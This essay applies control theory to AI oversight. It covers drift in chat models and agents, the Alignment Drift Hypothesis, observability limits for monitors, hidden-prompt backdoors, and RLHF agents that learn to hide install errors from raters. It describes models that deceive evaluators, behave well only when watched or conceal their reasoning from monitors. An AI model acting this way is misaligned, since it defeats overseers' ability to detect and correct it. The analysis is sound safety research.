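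The fits are also noisy, since an eight-turn conversation contains only seven changes. For the smaller Llama with reminders, b was −2.44. Taken literally, any deviation from the steady level would switch sign and grow by 44 percent each turn. The larger Llama's estimated steady level on this task rose slightly with reminders, from 14.8 to 15.7.

Drift can stay bounded even when small deviations grow. The atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in a weather forecast grow, but they stay bounded because two forecasts can't differ by more than the weather itself varies. To find out whether small deviations in a conversation grow or die out, researchers would have to start two copies of it with a slight difference and track the gap between them.

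Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied drift inside the model in *The Assistant Axis*. They had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 characters, such as a bard or a ghost, and recorded the models' internal signals. The Assistant Axis is the direction defined by the average difference between these signals and the ones the models produce as ordinary assistants. A model's position along it shows how close the model is to its usual character.

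Other AI models then played users in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas. The tested models stayed close to their usual character in coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. This happened with all three tested models and all three simulated users.

The latest user message predicted 53 to 77 percent of the variation in the model's next position, but only 10 percent of the variation in how far it moved from its previous one. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mostly on what the user has just said and much less on the model's previous position. If so, a deviation would tend to disappear once the user changes the subject. However, the analysis didn't include the previous position as a predictor, so it can't rule out that earlier deviations persist. The user also responds to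 the model, so a deviation could grow through their exchange even if the model alone had no tendency to drift.

Models tended to give more harmful answers when they were further from their usual character. Lu and colleagues put the models into various roles and asked them harmful questions, and the models' positions had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers. The role also mattered, since a demon gave more harmful answers than an angel even though both were about equally far from the assistant. The researchers then set a minimum position along the axis and adjusted a model's internal signals whenever it fell below that minimum. This removed nearly 60 percent of Qwen's and Llama's harmful answers to prompts designed to provoke harm through role-play, without lowering their scores on tests of ability.

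The average rate of a behavior over a conversation can also hide changes in when it occurs. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 20-turn conversations in which a simulated user showed signs of delusion or conspiratorial thinking. In the ChatGPT interface, GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred the user to outside help about equally often overall. GPT-4o did so most often at turn 4 and less often later, while GPT-5 did so increasingly often until near the end.

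### Drift in long-running agents

An agent can drift further than a chatbot because its actions change the situation it faces next. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated trading job in which an agent has to maximize profit while messages and news push it toward low-emission stocks. The drift score, from 0 to 1, is essentially the share of the budget in the wrong stocks. Over 30 steps the older GPT-4o-mini drifted, but every newer model tested stayed at or very near zero.

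They then gave the newer models GPT-4o-mini's record of those 30 steps and had them continue for 10 more. This test comes closer to measuring stability because it starts the agent away from its goal and checks whether the agent returns. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but had trouble getting back to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

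In a harder version, the agent had to minimize emissions for 32 steps and then switch to pursuing profit. When models took over a record that had already drifted, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero deviation within 10 steps. Most of the others bought the right stocks with new money but failed to sell the old ones, so part of the deviation remained in their holdings even though they had identified the goal.

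These results suggest that an agent can be stable near its goal and unstable further away. If that holds more generally, tests that start every agent with a clean record will overestimate agents' ability to recover. But Menon and colleagues started from a large deviation that another model had produced, so they didn't measure how fast an agent's own small errors grow. Results also varied between runs, and an inherited record had quite a different effect in a second simulation, set in an emergency room.

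*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) separates two causes of agent drift. In commitment drift, the goal is missing from the agent's later context, and the error compounds even when each context is short. In binding drift, the goal is still there, but the agent loses track of which object the goal refers to. Repeating the goal should help with commitment drift, but it may do little for an agent that remembers the goal and applies it to the wrong file.

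*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that drift is hard to catch as it happens because it builds up from actions that each look plausible. Checking the finished work may reveal the drift only after the agent has wasted a lot of effort. The paper therefore uses reinforcement learning to train a second agent that detects and corrects drift while the first one works.

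### The Alignment Drift Hypothesis

Restarting an agent clears its context, but changes to its weights or long-term memory remain and can accumulate. In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal (2025) propose the Alignment Drift Hypothesis, which holds that an initially aligned AI system will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers select for alignment at each step using fixed and unreliable measures.

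They compare alignment to the heat in a warm pot. Heat concentrated in one place is a very specific arrangement that random motion spreads out. Alignment is also a specific arrangement, so random changes to a model would tend to destroy it. Developers can resist this by removing models that look misaligned, but misalignment that their tests miss would remain and become more common.

Clymer and colleagues raise a serious objection to their own argument. Misalignment has to stay hidden to survive, and a model that is misaligned but passes every test is also a very specific arrangement. Why should random changes lead from one narrow target to another? The counting argument offers an answer, but it needs three claims to be true:

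- Among models that perform equally well in training, far more are covertly misaligned than aligned.
- Training can move from the aligned models to the misaligned ones through small changes that never make performance much worse.
- After many training steps, a model is more likely to end up in a larger region of possible models than a smaller one, wherever it started.

Clymer and colleagues knew of no tests of these claims. The argument holds even if the direction is neutral rather than unstable. A change that training neither rewards nor penalizes will persist without being amplified, and many small random changes of this kind can add up to a large one. A low growth rate would therefore not by itself refute the hypothesis.

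One simulation of how fast such drift might be starts with 10,000 aligned agents. Each agent has a fixed probability of becoming misaligned at each step, and its misalignment is either always detectable or never detectable. At each step, developers remove the misaligned agents they can detect and replace them with new aligned ones. The new agents take their drift probability and detectability from values in the current population.

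Alignment fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. If it drops by two percentage points between steps 10 and 20, it drops by about two more between steps 20 and 40, and again between steps 40 and 80. This happens because fast drift shows up early, and the developers remove the agents in which they can detect it. After n steps, the remaining agents typically take about n steps to drift, so the alignment lost per step is roughly proportional to 1/n, and adding up 1/n over many steps gives a logarithm.

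This slowdown depends on having enough slow-drifting agents at the start. When Clymer and colleagues began with fewer of them, more undetectable misalignment built up before the drift slowed. The simulation may also be optimistic about selection. Developers typically run many copies of a few models, and copies with the same weights probably have similar tendencies to drift, which leaves less variety to select from. On the other hand, the simulated developers never improve their tests, as real ones could. (In another toy model in the same post, the detector itself becomes less accurate as training continues.)

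In a small experiment, Clymer and colleagues also trained Llama-3-70B on ordinary instruction-following examples that neither rewarded nor discouraged misalignment, then gave it scenarios in which it could protect itself by breaking the law. Llama showed little drift. With GPT-4o-mini, misalignment rose and then fell again, which the hypothesis doesn't predict, and the researchers could not explain the difference between the models.

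They themselves think the hypothesis is probably false for current AI agents. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, had no training in honesty or harmlessness, but its written reasoning appeared mostly benign. Most of the misalignment they had seen looked like characters from the training text or behavior that training had rewarded. They still consider the hypothesis possible for more capable systems, which may be better at hiding misalignment and will have more training and longer memories.

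A commenter on the post by Clymer and colleagues doubted that developers will start with an aligned powerful AI and only have to keep it aligned. The commenter also expected that damage to a model's fine-tuning would usually make it behave more like the raw text predictor it came from, which might be incoherent but would be unlikely to have misaligned goals.

### From one conversation to the next version

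A new session can remove drift that arose within a conversation, but drift through retraining affects every copy of the model and lasts until someone retrains the model again or restores an older version. The first is measured in turns and the second in rounds of training, so we can't use a result showing that divergence levels off after eight turns to predict what happens over eight retrainings.

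Long-term memory falls between the two because it can carry a deviation into new sessions without changing the weights. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* predicts that this risk will grow as companies give AI systems more persistent memory and more access to shared context. Of the company reports it discusses, only Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos explicitly considered misalignment spreading in this way.

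Most direct measurements of drift over time cover single conversations or agent runs, while studies of retraining usually compare a model before and after a change. Kirgis and colleagues tested GPT-5 in October 2025 under the same model name that an earlier benchmark had used in August. In August the model had shown about ten times as much harmful behavior as helpful behavior, and by October the ratio had roughly reversed. The change was an improvement, but comparing two dates can't show whether one update made the next deviation larger.

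*How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) measured 15 aspects of alignment as models learned new tasks. Training on example answers caused the largest changes, which also accumulated fastest. Reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards caused much smaller changes. Adding a KL penalty partly limited the drift from training on example answers. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) preserved alignment better by leaving out the training examples with the largest gradients, although the benefit was modest for Llama 3.1.

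Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained two small models on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful from none to all. In Llama 3.1 8B, both the internal signals and the answers shifted further as the share rose. In Qwen3.5-9B, which reasons before answering, the internal signals also shifted steadily, but the answers looked no different from those of a model trained only on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90 percent. When Kaplan switched off Qwen's reasoning, its answers shifted steadily too.

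## What outputs can reveal about a hidden state

An overseer who read only the answers of Kaplan's Qwen model would have missed most of the change in its internal signals. Control theorists call a system observable if its hidden state can be worked out from its outputs. For simple systems, they can calculate whether this is true.

### Two quantities and one sensor

A system is observable if someone who knows its equations and inputs can work out its state from a record of its outputs. If two different starting states would produce the same record, nobody could work out from it which one was real, so the system is not observable.

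Suppose a system has two quantities, v (visible) and h (hidden). At each step, v shrinks to 0.9 times its previous value and h grows to 1.1 times its previous value. A sensor reads only v. If h starts at 0.01, it reaches about 1.17 after 50 steps. Meanwhile, the readings of v fall smoothly toward zero, so an engineer watching the sensor would think the system was settling down. The readings would be the same if h had started at 0 or at 100.

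Rudolf Kálmán found a general test for this. As Montanari, Duan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Functional observability and target state estimation in large-scale networks*, it uses a matrix A, which carries the state forward in time, and a matrix C, which gives the sensor readings for any state. The engineer stacks C, CA, CA² and so on, up to CAⁿ⁻¹ for a system with n state variables. The system is observable if the stack has rank n, meaning that it contains n rows that are not combinations of one another. Here n is 2, and the rows show how much v and h each contribute to two successive readings:

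- reading now: 1 × v + 0 × h
- reading one step later: 0.9 × v + 0 × h

The later row is just 0.9 times the earlier one, so the rank is 1 and the test fails.

Now let h feed into v with a weight of 0.1, so that the next v is 0.9v + 0.1h. The later row becomes this same expression, so the rank is 2 and two readings are enough to find h. If the sensor shows 1 and then 0.901, the engineer subtracts 0.9 from 0.901 and divides the remaining 0.001 by 0.1, which gives h = 0.01.

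Dividing by 0.1 also magnifies the sensor's errors. If the two readings have independent errors of the same typical size, the typical error in h is √(1 + 0.9²) / 0.1, or about 13, times as large. With a weight of 0.001 instead of 0.1, it is about 1,300 times as large. Kálmán's test gives the same answer in both cases because it checks only whether the rows are linearly independent, not by how much.

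The difference matters because h is growing. Suppose the sensor's typical error is 0.01 and the engineer uses only the latest two readings. With a weight of 0.1, h becomes larger than the error in its estimate after 28 steps. With a weight of 0.001, this takes 76 steps, and by then h is about 1,400 times its original size. A longer record makes the estimate much more accurate. With ten readings, the best estimate of h's starting value multiplies the sensor error by about 0.7 for a weight of 0.1 and 73 for a weight of 0.001, if the engineer knows the equations exactly and nothing else disturbs the system.

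To measure how visible a state is, engineers use the observability Gramian. For two readings, this is the matrix

- W = CᵀC + (CA)ᵀ(CA)

with one more term for each further reading. For any starting state x, the number xᵀWx is the sum of the squares of the readings that x would produce without noise. Starting from v = 0 and h = 1, it is 0.01 with a weight of 0.1, one millionth with a weight of 0.001, and zero with no coupling. The inverse of W gives the noise factors above. For systems that evolve continuously, an integral replaces the sum, as in *On the Popov-Belevitch-Hautus tests for functional observability and output controllability* (2024).

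*When do World Models Successfully Learn Dynamical Systems?* (2025) gives another version of the test, based on eigenvectors, which are patterns that keep their shape while they grow or shrink. The system is observable if every such pattern produces a nonzero reading. In the example, the growing pattern contains half a unit of v for each unit of h when the weight is 0.1, but only 0.005 units when the weight is 0.001. Similarly, a disposition that very rarely affects what an overseer's tests measure would be visible in principle, but it could become large before anyone distinguished it from noise.

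### Hidden parts that die out

If h in the uncoupled system halves at each step instead of growing, it remains just as invisible but falls from 0.01 to about 0.00001 in ten steps. An engineer can guess any starting value for h and run the same equation forward, and the error in the guess will halve at each step. The estimate becomes accurate without any information from the sensor, because the effect of the starting value shrinks toward zero.

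Systems like this are detectable, meaning that any part of the state the outputs don't reveal dies out by itself. *Unified Eigenvalue–Eigenspace Criteria for Functional Properties of Linear Systems* (Fernando, 2026) defines detectability by applying the observability test only to the patterns that don't die out. A pattern that stays the same size doesn't die out, so it still has to pass the test. If h kept its value at every step, an error of 0.01 in the engineer's guess would remain forever. If each step also added an independent random change of typical size 0.01, the accumulated change would typically reach 0.1 after 100 steps and 1 after 10,000. The Alignment Drift Hypothesis describes this kind of build-up.

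By the same reasoning, drift within a conversation would matter less if it vanished when the session ended, even if no test had found it. But detectability concerns only where the state ends up, and an agent could delete someone's files before its drift died out.

### Recovering only the quantities that matter

An engineer often doesn't need to know the whole state. A quantity is functionally observable if a record of the outputs determines it, even when the rest of the state stays unknown. In the uncoupled system, v is functionally observable, but h and the sum v + h are not. To test a quantity, the engineer writes it as another row, such as 1 × v + 1 × h, and adds it to Kálmán's stack. If the rank doesn't rise, the outputs determine that quantity.

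Fernando gives a short proof. If a change to the starting state doesn't affect the outputs, the states with and without it produce the same record. The record can therefore determine the quantity of interest only if every such change leaves that quantity unchanged. Conversely, if every such change leaves it unchanged, any two states that fit the record give the same value for it.

Montanari and colleagues adapted the test to work on a diagram of a large network, with an arrow from each variable to every variable it influences. If each variable also influences its own next value, a target can be recovered when a path of arrows leads from it to a sensor, except for special coincidences in the numbers. One of their examples has ten variables and two sensors. One variable has no path to either sensor, so the full system is unobservable, with a rank of 9. But the target variable does have a path,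 and an estimator that tracks only two quantities can recover it.

Removing a sensor can make this harder without making it impossible. In a variant of that network, the estimator again needed to track two quantities with both sensors, but seven with only one. Montanari and colleagues also applied the method to epidemics, using data from areas with enough testing to estimate how many people were infected in areas with little testing.

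Under the functional version of detectability in *Nonlinear Functional Estimation* (2023), each pattern in a linear system must die out, be observable, or have no effect on the wanted quantity. Treating a small effect as no effect can be risky. With the coupling at 0.001, an engineer who cares only about v might ignore h, but h keeps growing and pushes v up to 1 after about 104 steps.

### What corrections can reach

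Controllability is the counterpart of observability for inputs. A system is controllable if inputs can bring it from any state to any other. Kálmán also showed that any linear system can be divided into four parts, according to whether outputs reveal them and whether inputs can change them.

| | Inputs can change it | Inputs can't change it |
|---|---|---|
| **Outputs reveal it** | The engineer can find and correct a deviation | The engineer can watch a deviation but not stop it |
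| **Outputs don't reveal it** | Inputs can disturb it without anyone noticing | The engineer can neither notice a deviation nor affect it |

Suppose the engineer can add a correction to v but not to h. In the uncoupled system, h is in the bottom right of the table. If h feeds into v, h moves to the top right, because the engineer can calculate its value but still can't stop its growth.

The bottom-left case is perhaps the most worrying for AI oversight. Suppose again that the quantities are uncoupled, and that any correction acts on v and h equally. The system starts with v = 1 and h = 0. To bring v to zero, the engineer applies a correction of −0.9, which cancels the 0.9 that v would otherwise have at the next step. The sensor reads zero from then on. But the correction has also moved h from 0 to −0.9, and after ten more steps h is about −2.3. Without the correction, h would have stayed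 at zero and v would have faded by itself.

Retraining could do something similar, because it changes weights that affect many kinds of behavior, while the overseer checks only some of those behaviors. Studies of models learning new tasks have found unintended shifts in alignment, which researchers could measure only because they had tests for them.

Montanari and colleagues point out that estimating part of a system is harder than controlling part of it. Suppose an engineer wants v + h to equal zero but can see and change only v. Whatever h is, some correction to v gives the right sum, so the sum counts as controllable. But the engineer doesn't know which correction to make because h is hidden.

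### Mirror images in the Lorenz equations

Kálmán's test is for linear systems. In nonlinear ones, two states can be far apart and still produce identical records. The toy model of the atmosphere that Lorenz published in 1963 is an example. It describes a layer of fluid heated from below:

- dx/dt = σ(y − x)
- dy/dt = ρx − y − xz
- dz/dt = xy − βz

Here x is the speed at which the fluid turns over, and its sign gives the direction of rotation. The variable y is the temperature difference between the rising and sinking fluid, and z measures how far the vertical temperature profile departs from a straight line. With the usual settings (σ = 10, ρ = 28 and β = 8/3), the system is chaotic.

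Suppose an instrument records only z. If x and y both change sign, their product xy stays the same, and so does the equation for z. The equations for x and y produce mirrored paths. A fluid that starts at (5, 5, 25) therefore gives the same record of z as one that starts at (−5, −5, 25). The instrument can't show which way the fluid is turning, even with perfect readings and unlimited time.

Louis Pecora and Thomas Carroll found in 1990 that other variables do better. They took two identical systems and fed one variable from the original into a copy, in which the other two variables started from different values. In their simulations, x alone was enough to make the copy catch up with the original, and so was y, but z was not. Balmforth, Tresser and colleagues (1997), in *Master-slave synchronization and the Lorenz equations*, collected short proofs of all three results. For x, they take the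 squared distance between two copies that receive the same record of x:

- rate of change of (squared distance) = −2 × (gap in y)² − 2β × (gap in z)²

This is negative until both gaps are zero, so the copies always converge. With β = 8/3, the distance at least halves every 0.69 units of model time. When y is the known variable, the error in x decays to zero by itself, and then the error in z does too.

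When z is the known variable, the remaining equations are linear in x and y, so a copy that starts with x and y both 1 percent too large will keep them 1 percent too large. One Lyapunov exponent is zero and the other is negative, so the error has a neutral direction, along which it neither grows nor shrinks exponentially. Balmforth and colleagues showed that some earlier papers were wrong to report that such errors grow exponentially.

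A better way of using the readings might remove the 1 percent error, but no method can recover the lost sign. Balmforth and colleagues pointed out that the mirror symmetry makes success impossible for a method other researchers had tried, which fed z into the copy at intervals and let it run freely in between. Simulations of that method had given convincing signs of success, including negative Lyapunov exponents, but these exponents describe only how small differences behave, so they can't rule out a copy that ends up near the mirror image.

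A common test for nonlinear systems has the same limitation. It checks whether every small change to the state would alter the reading or at least one of its successive rates of change. Ozan and Wynn (2026), in *A sliding mode observer perspective on chaos synchronisation of turbulent flows*, explain that this check is only local. To recover the state, an engineer also needs states that are far apart to give different lists of readings and rates. The variable z passes the local check almost everywhere but fails this wider requirement. *Testing Dynamical System Variables for Reconstruction* (2018) found that one published observability index did not account for the symmetry. The index gave z a score of 0.36 for reconstructing the full system, while a statistic that detects the symmetry gave 0.048.

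Measuring x is good enough for a different reason. The engineer can work out y from the rate of change of x, then the product xz from the rate of change of y, and divide by x to get z. This division fails when x passes through zero, so z is briefly unobservable. The brief loss does no lasting harm because the equation for z reduces to dz/dt = −βz at that moment, so an existing error in z shrinks by itself.

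Overseers may also face different hidden states that produce the same outputs. A model that has the goals its developers intended could produce the same test record as one that behaves well only when its inputs suggest someone is watching. Testing many small variations of the same prompts would be like the local check, because it compares the model with similar models.

### The context window as the state

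In *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024) asked whether language models are observable. They kept the weights fixed and treated the context window, the recent text that the model can read, as the model's state. At each step the model adds a token to the end of the window, and the oldest token drops out.

Their main theorem is that after t steps, an observer can reconstruct the last t tokens of the state from the outputs, and once t equals the window length, the observer can reconstruct the whole state. The proof is very short. In a window of four tokens, the model has written the newest token after one step and all four after four steps, and the user has read each one. The argument works for any rule for choosing tokens, as long as every chosen token is visible.

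Reconstructing the current window does not necessarily recover the original prompt, which may have dropped out of the window long ago. But an observer who also knows the prompt knows the whole state from the start. An ordinary text-only model with no hidden input is therefore fully transparent in this limited sense.

This result doesn't hold when the model has a system prompt that the user can't see. Liu and colleagues tested this with GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B, both already old models by then. They put one of 100 possible hidden tokens before a user's prompt and had the model write up to 100 tokens, always choosing the most probable one. The largest group of hidden tokens that led to exactly the same text contained about 35 percent of them for GPT-2 and 20 percent for Llama. When the hidden prompt was a blend of several tokens' internal representations, the figures were 70 and 15 percent.

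These percentages are hard to apply to real products because a single random token probably has no effect on many answers, while a real system prompt may run to thousands of words. Failing to distinguish two hidden prompts is dangerous when the model behaves identically under both at first but differently later. It matters little if the model would behave identically under both in every conversation.

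Liu and colleagues produced this deliberately by searching for hidden prompts that would make the model match its normal output for a while and then write something harmful. In one example, a user asks whether large language models are dangerous. Llama begins with the same explanation of language models under the harmless and malicious prompts, but under the malicious one it then tells the user to visit an outside link. The search took less than ten minutes on consumer graphics cards.

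Users can improve their chances of identifying a hidden state by choosing what to ask. Liu and colleagues optimized a user prompt for GPT-2 so that different hidden tokens would produce different replies. The largest group of tokens it failed to distinguish contained only 1 percent of the 1,000 hidden tokens tested. Ordinary prompts did much worse, so a record of normal use may reveal far less than an equally long record of deliberate probing.

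Whether a system is observable also depends on the observer. The company that wrote the system prompt can read it, so the prompt is hidden only from users and from outside auditors without access.

### What the theorem leaves out

Liu and colleagues' theorem is about the text in a model's context window. An overseer also wants to know the model's dispositions, including what the same weights would do with different text. Two models could have identical context windows and give identical answers to every prompt anyone has tried, while only one of them would sabotage its work after reading a certain phrase. The theorem applies to both models, but an overseer can learn from it only which text each is responding to, not how either would respond to the phrase.

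No overseer can close this gap by testing every prompt, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ prompts of just ten tokens. Overseers have to assume that behavior in untested contexts resembles behavior in tested ones, and that assumption doesn't come from the theorem.

Later work covers states other than the text. Amo Alonso and Pavone give each of their nested loops its own state. In the innermost loop, the state is a token's representation; in the loop over layers, it is the activations; during generation, it is the partly finished reply; and during interaction with the world, it is the whole context. A sensor could therefore be put in several places besides the context window.

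Mamba is a language model that compresses earlier text into an internal state of fixed size instead of rereading it. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) uses a calculation like the one for the observability Gramian to score how strongly each input token affects all of Mamba's later outputs. A token with a low score would leave little trace in what the model writes. Someone with the weights and the complete input could still recover the internal state by rerunning the model, but a user who sees only the replies could not.

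Most language models that reason before answering write out their intermediate steps, which a monitor can read. But researchers have also built models that reason without text by feeding internal vectors back into themselves. In a second theorem, Liu and colleagues proved that some models of this kind are neither observable nor reconstructible. They did so by describing one whose visible output would be the same whatever state it started in.

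This existence proof shows that the guarantee for ordinary text models doesn't carry over, though not that every such model hides its state. Liu and colleagues also tested GPT-2 and Llama with a simple hidden memory that carried information from one internal state to the next step. The observer didn't know one of the memory's settings. Up to about 80 percent of the possible settings gave identical text in GPT-2, and up to 30 percent in Llama. They had not trained either model to use such a memory, so a trained one might behave quite differently.

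### Do the weights reveal everything?

Beren Millidge considers an AI almost fully observable in theory because its developers can look inside it. This is right by Kálmán's definition, because when the sensors read every state variable, the matrix C passes the rank test by itself and nothing is left to infer. Weather forecasters are far from being able to measure every variable in the atmosphere's state.

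Developers can also copy an AI system, put each copy into a different situation, and restore the original afterwards. Forecasters can't do this with the atmosphere, because there is only one and they can't return it to an earlier state.

Developers want to know things like whether the system would hide a mistake from its user, rather than the value of a particular weight. *Functional observability and subspace reconstruction in nonlinear systems* (2023) extends functional observability to wanted quantities of the form z = g(x), where x is the state and g can be any suitable nonlinear function. To test whether the measurements determine z, an engineer must be able to write down g. AI developers, by contrast, know x completely but have no usable formula for g. They can find out how a model behaves in one context by running it, but they have no general way to read its behavior in all contexts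 from its weights.

Comparing weights directly doesn't help much either, because the size of a difference in weights isn't a reliable guide to how much behavior differs. If a developer swaps two units in one layer of a network, together with all their connections, many weights change and the behavior stays exactly the same. But small changes to the weights can undo a model's safety training, which Amo Alonso and Pavone list as a weakness of RLHF.

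Internal signals have been more useful than raw weights. They revealed the change in Kaplan's Qwen model before its answers did. In the Assistant Axis experiments, a model's position along the axis accounted for roughly 15 to 27 percent of the variation in its rate of harmful answers, so it is a real but weak measurement. Auditing experiments, in which people search a model for a planted fault, test more directly how useful such access is.

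Millidge's own caveat about interpretability makes the disagreement narrower than it first looks. Developers already have all the numbers, so better sensors of the usual kind would add nothing. They still lack a way to translate those numbers into predictions about behavior, and the word "observable" tends to hide the need for that translation.

### How much of the state an overseer needs

Perhaps an overseer can manage without a complete translation. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (Gopinath, 2026) argues that what matters is whether overseers can estimate enough of the state, with adequate uncertainty bounds, to support the interventions they need to make. Gopinath's doctoral work was on observers, which are programs that estimate a system's hidden state from its measurable outputs. An early motivation was test pilots' complaint that they could no longer feel how the aircraft was behaving,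 because the autopilot had cut the link between the joystick and the control surfaces. Gopinath proposed moving the joystick according to an estimate of the aircraft's state. The pilots needed only enough of that state to judge the aircraft's condition and decide whether to take over.

Gopinath's design for teams of AI agents goes further by not interpreting the agents' reasoning at all. Agents can propose anything, and a checker decides which proposals take effect. In one example, two agents share a budget of 10, and a human or AI supervisor signs only totals of up to 5. One agent spends 2 with the supervisor's signature. The other has permission to act alone and proposes spending 6. The checker adds the two amounts, finds that the total of 8 is within the budget, and allows the payment.

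In the same example, the supervisor's record still shows the 2 it signed for, and the supervisor would not have signed for 8. The checker can enforce the budget from the total alone, but it can't enforce the supervisor's own preferences, which nobody had given it. Gopinath acknowledges this and warns that anyone relying on the signed record has to keep the difference in mind.

The argument seems right, and it fits the mathematics of functional observability. But that mathematics also shows that "enough of the state" can be much larger than the quantity of interest. In the network example, the estimator had to track seven quantities to recover one. The estimated part of the state has to include anything that will affect the target later, as h affected v. Engineers can list those influences for a budget, but nobody yet knows what to list for a model's dispositions.

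How much an overseer needs to know also depends on the intervention. An overseer deciding whether to block a payment has to judge only that payment and the money already spent, but one deciding whether to release a model to millions of people has to predict what it will do in situations nobody has tried. Gopinath recommends that monitors classify each condition a safety argument relies on as established, violated or unknown, and not treat a lack of detected violations as proof that the condition holds. When a condition is unknown, the overseer needs to get outside evidence, limit the system more cautiously, or make a weaker claim about its safety.

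## When human feedback cannot tell good behavior from bad

Raters in RLHF usually judge an AI agent's work from an answer or a log, without seeing everything the agent did. If a bad run and a better one leave the same log, a rater can't score them differently. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyzes what training does in this case. In its model, the agent tries both kinds of behavior and people judge both, so missing feedback isn't the problem.

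### A rater who sees only part of the run

An agent's run is a sequence of states. Each state carries a reward, and the run's return, G, is the sum of these rewards. The return stands for what the evaluator actually wants. But the evaluator sees only observations, such as the lines of a log, and has to guess which run produced them. The guess is a belief, B(s | o), which gives a probability to each possible run s after the observations o. The evaluator scores what they see by averaging over this belief:

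- perceived return of o = sum over all runs s of B(s | o) × G(s)

The evaluator's choices between logs follow the formula used for reward models. Here d is the difference in perceived return multiplied by k, a number that measures how consistently the evaluator picks the run that looks better.

Standard RLHF treats each choice as a judgment of the full run, so it learns the perceived return and trains the agent to maximize it. In data assimilation terms, the developer is using the wrong observation operator by assuming the evaluator saw the full run.

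### An error that leaves no trace

In the paper's main example, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package that needs them. It can install CUDA openly, so that the log shows either a success or an error. Or it can redirect error messages, so that a success still appears in the log but a failure leaves nothing. The evaluator would subtract an extra penalty r for a hidden failure.

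| What happened after the drivers | What the log shows | True return |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | Drivers, CUDA | 11 |
| CUDA failed openly | Drivers, error | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | Drivers only | −4 − r |
| Agent stopped without trying | Drivers only | 1 |

Let h be the probability that the evaluator gives to a hidden failure after seeing a log with only the drivers. The perceived return of that log is h × (−4 − r) + (1 − h) × 1, or 1 − h(5 + r). An open failure scores −4, so a hidden one looks better whenever

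- h < 5 / (5 + r)

With r = 1, the threshold is 5/6. Even an evaluator who is 80 percent sure that the agent hid a failure gives the log a value of −3.8, which is higher than −4, because there is a 20 percent chance that the agent never tried. A larger penalty lowers the threshold, which is 1/2 when r = 5.

Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, r is 1 and h is 0.5. The average true return is 3.5 for installing openly and 3 for hiding errors. But the average perceived return for hiding errors is 4.5, because the evaluator gives each hidden failure −2 instead of −5, so training selects the policy that hides errors. When Lang and colleagues varied r and h in simulations, the learned policy switched from hiding errors to installing openly exactly where the formula predicts.

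### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define a run's overestimation error as the amount by which its perceived return exceeds its true return, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the same in the other direction. They then compare a policy with a reference policy, using averages over the runs that each produces:

- Deceptive inflation: the policy has a higher overestimation error and a higher perceived return.
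- Overjustification: the policy has a lower underestimation error and a lower true return.

Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything. In the example, hiding errors is deceptive inflation, with an average overestimation error of 1.5, compared with zero for open installation.

Overjustification means giving up too much return to make a good impression. If CUDA has only a 10 percent chance of installing, the agent should stop after installing the drivers, for a return of 1. But if the evaluator is 90 percent sure that a drivers-only log hides a failure, it will estimate the return from stopping at −4.4. Training therefore selects an open attempt, which will probably fail and has an average return of −2.5, because its log shows that the agent hid nothing.

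Theorem 4.5 covers all such cases if observations are deterministic, meaning that a given run always produces the same observations. A policy that is best by perceived return but not by true return must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to a policy that is best by true return but not by perceived return.

The proof uses the fact that, for any policy, perceived return minus true return equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error. The policy that RLHF selects has a higher perceived return and a lower true return than the truly best policy, so this difference is larger for the selected policy. Its overestimation error must therefore be larger, which makes it a case of deceptive inflation, or its underestimation error must be smaller, which makes it a case of overjustification.

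A more skeptical evaluator doesn't necessarily help. In a second example, the agent installs Python and then tries to install NumPy, a Python library, which succeeds half the time. By default, a successful NumPy installation leaves no message, so the log looks the same as if the agent had stopped after Python. A verbose option shows that the installation succeeded, but it produces a long log, for which the evaluator loses 1 point. If the evaluator thinks a log without a NumPy message has more than a 30 percent chance of meaning success, the agent learns to stop early and take credit for installing NumPy; below 30 percent, it learns to use the verbose option. The default installation is actually the best choice, but standard RLHF never selects it, whatever the evaluator believes.

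### What a correct belief model can recover

A developer who knew the evaluator's beliefs could correct for them. Theorem 5.2 describes how much the developer could then learn from unlimited comparisons. Write the beliefs as a matrix B, with a row for each possible record of observations and a column for each run. The evaluator's choices depend on the return function G only through the product BG. The developer therefore can't distinguish G from any other return function of the form

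- G + G′ + c

where c is a constant and BG′ = 0. The functions that B turns into zero form its kernel. G′ must also be a return function that some assignment of rewards to states could produce. Lang and colleagues call the overlap of these two sets the ambiguity. If it contains only zero, the feedback fixes G up to the constant, which has no effect on which policy is best.

Feedback is ambiguous in the CUDA example because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was suppressing error messages. A developer can therefore learn only the average value of the two kinds of success from feedback. Both are actually worth 11, but if the evaluator considers them equally likely, values of 21 for success with suppression and 1 for success without it would produce exactly the same choices. With a 50 percent success rate and r = 1, these false values make suppression worth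 8 on average and installing without it worth −1.5. A developer who learned them would train the agent to hide errors, even with a perfect model of the evaluator.

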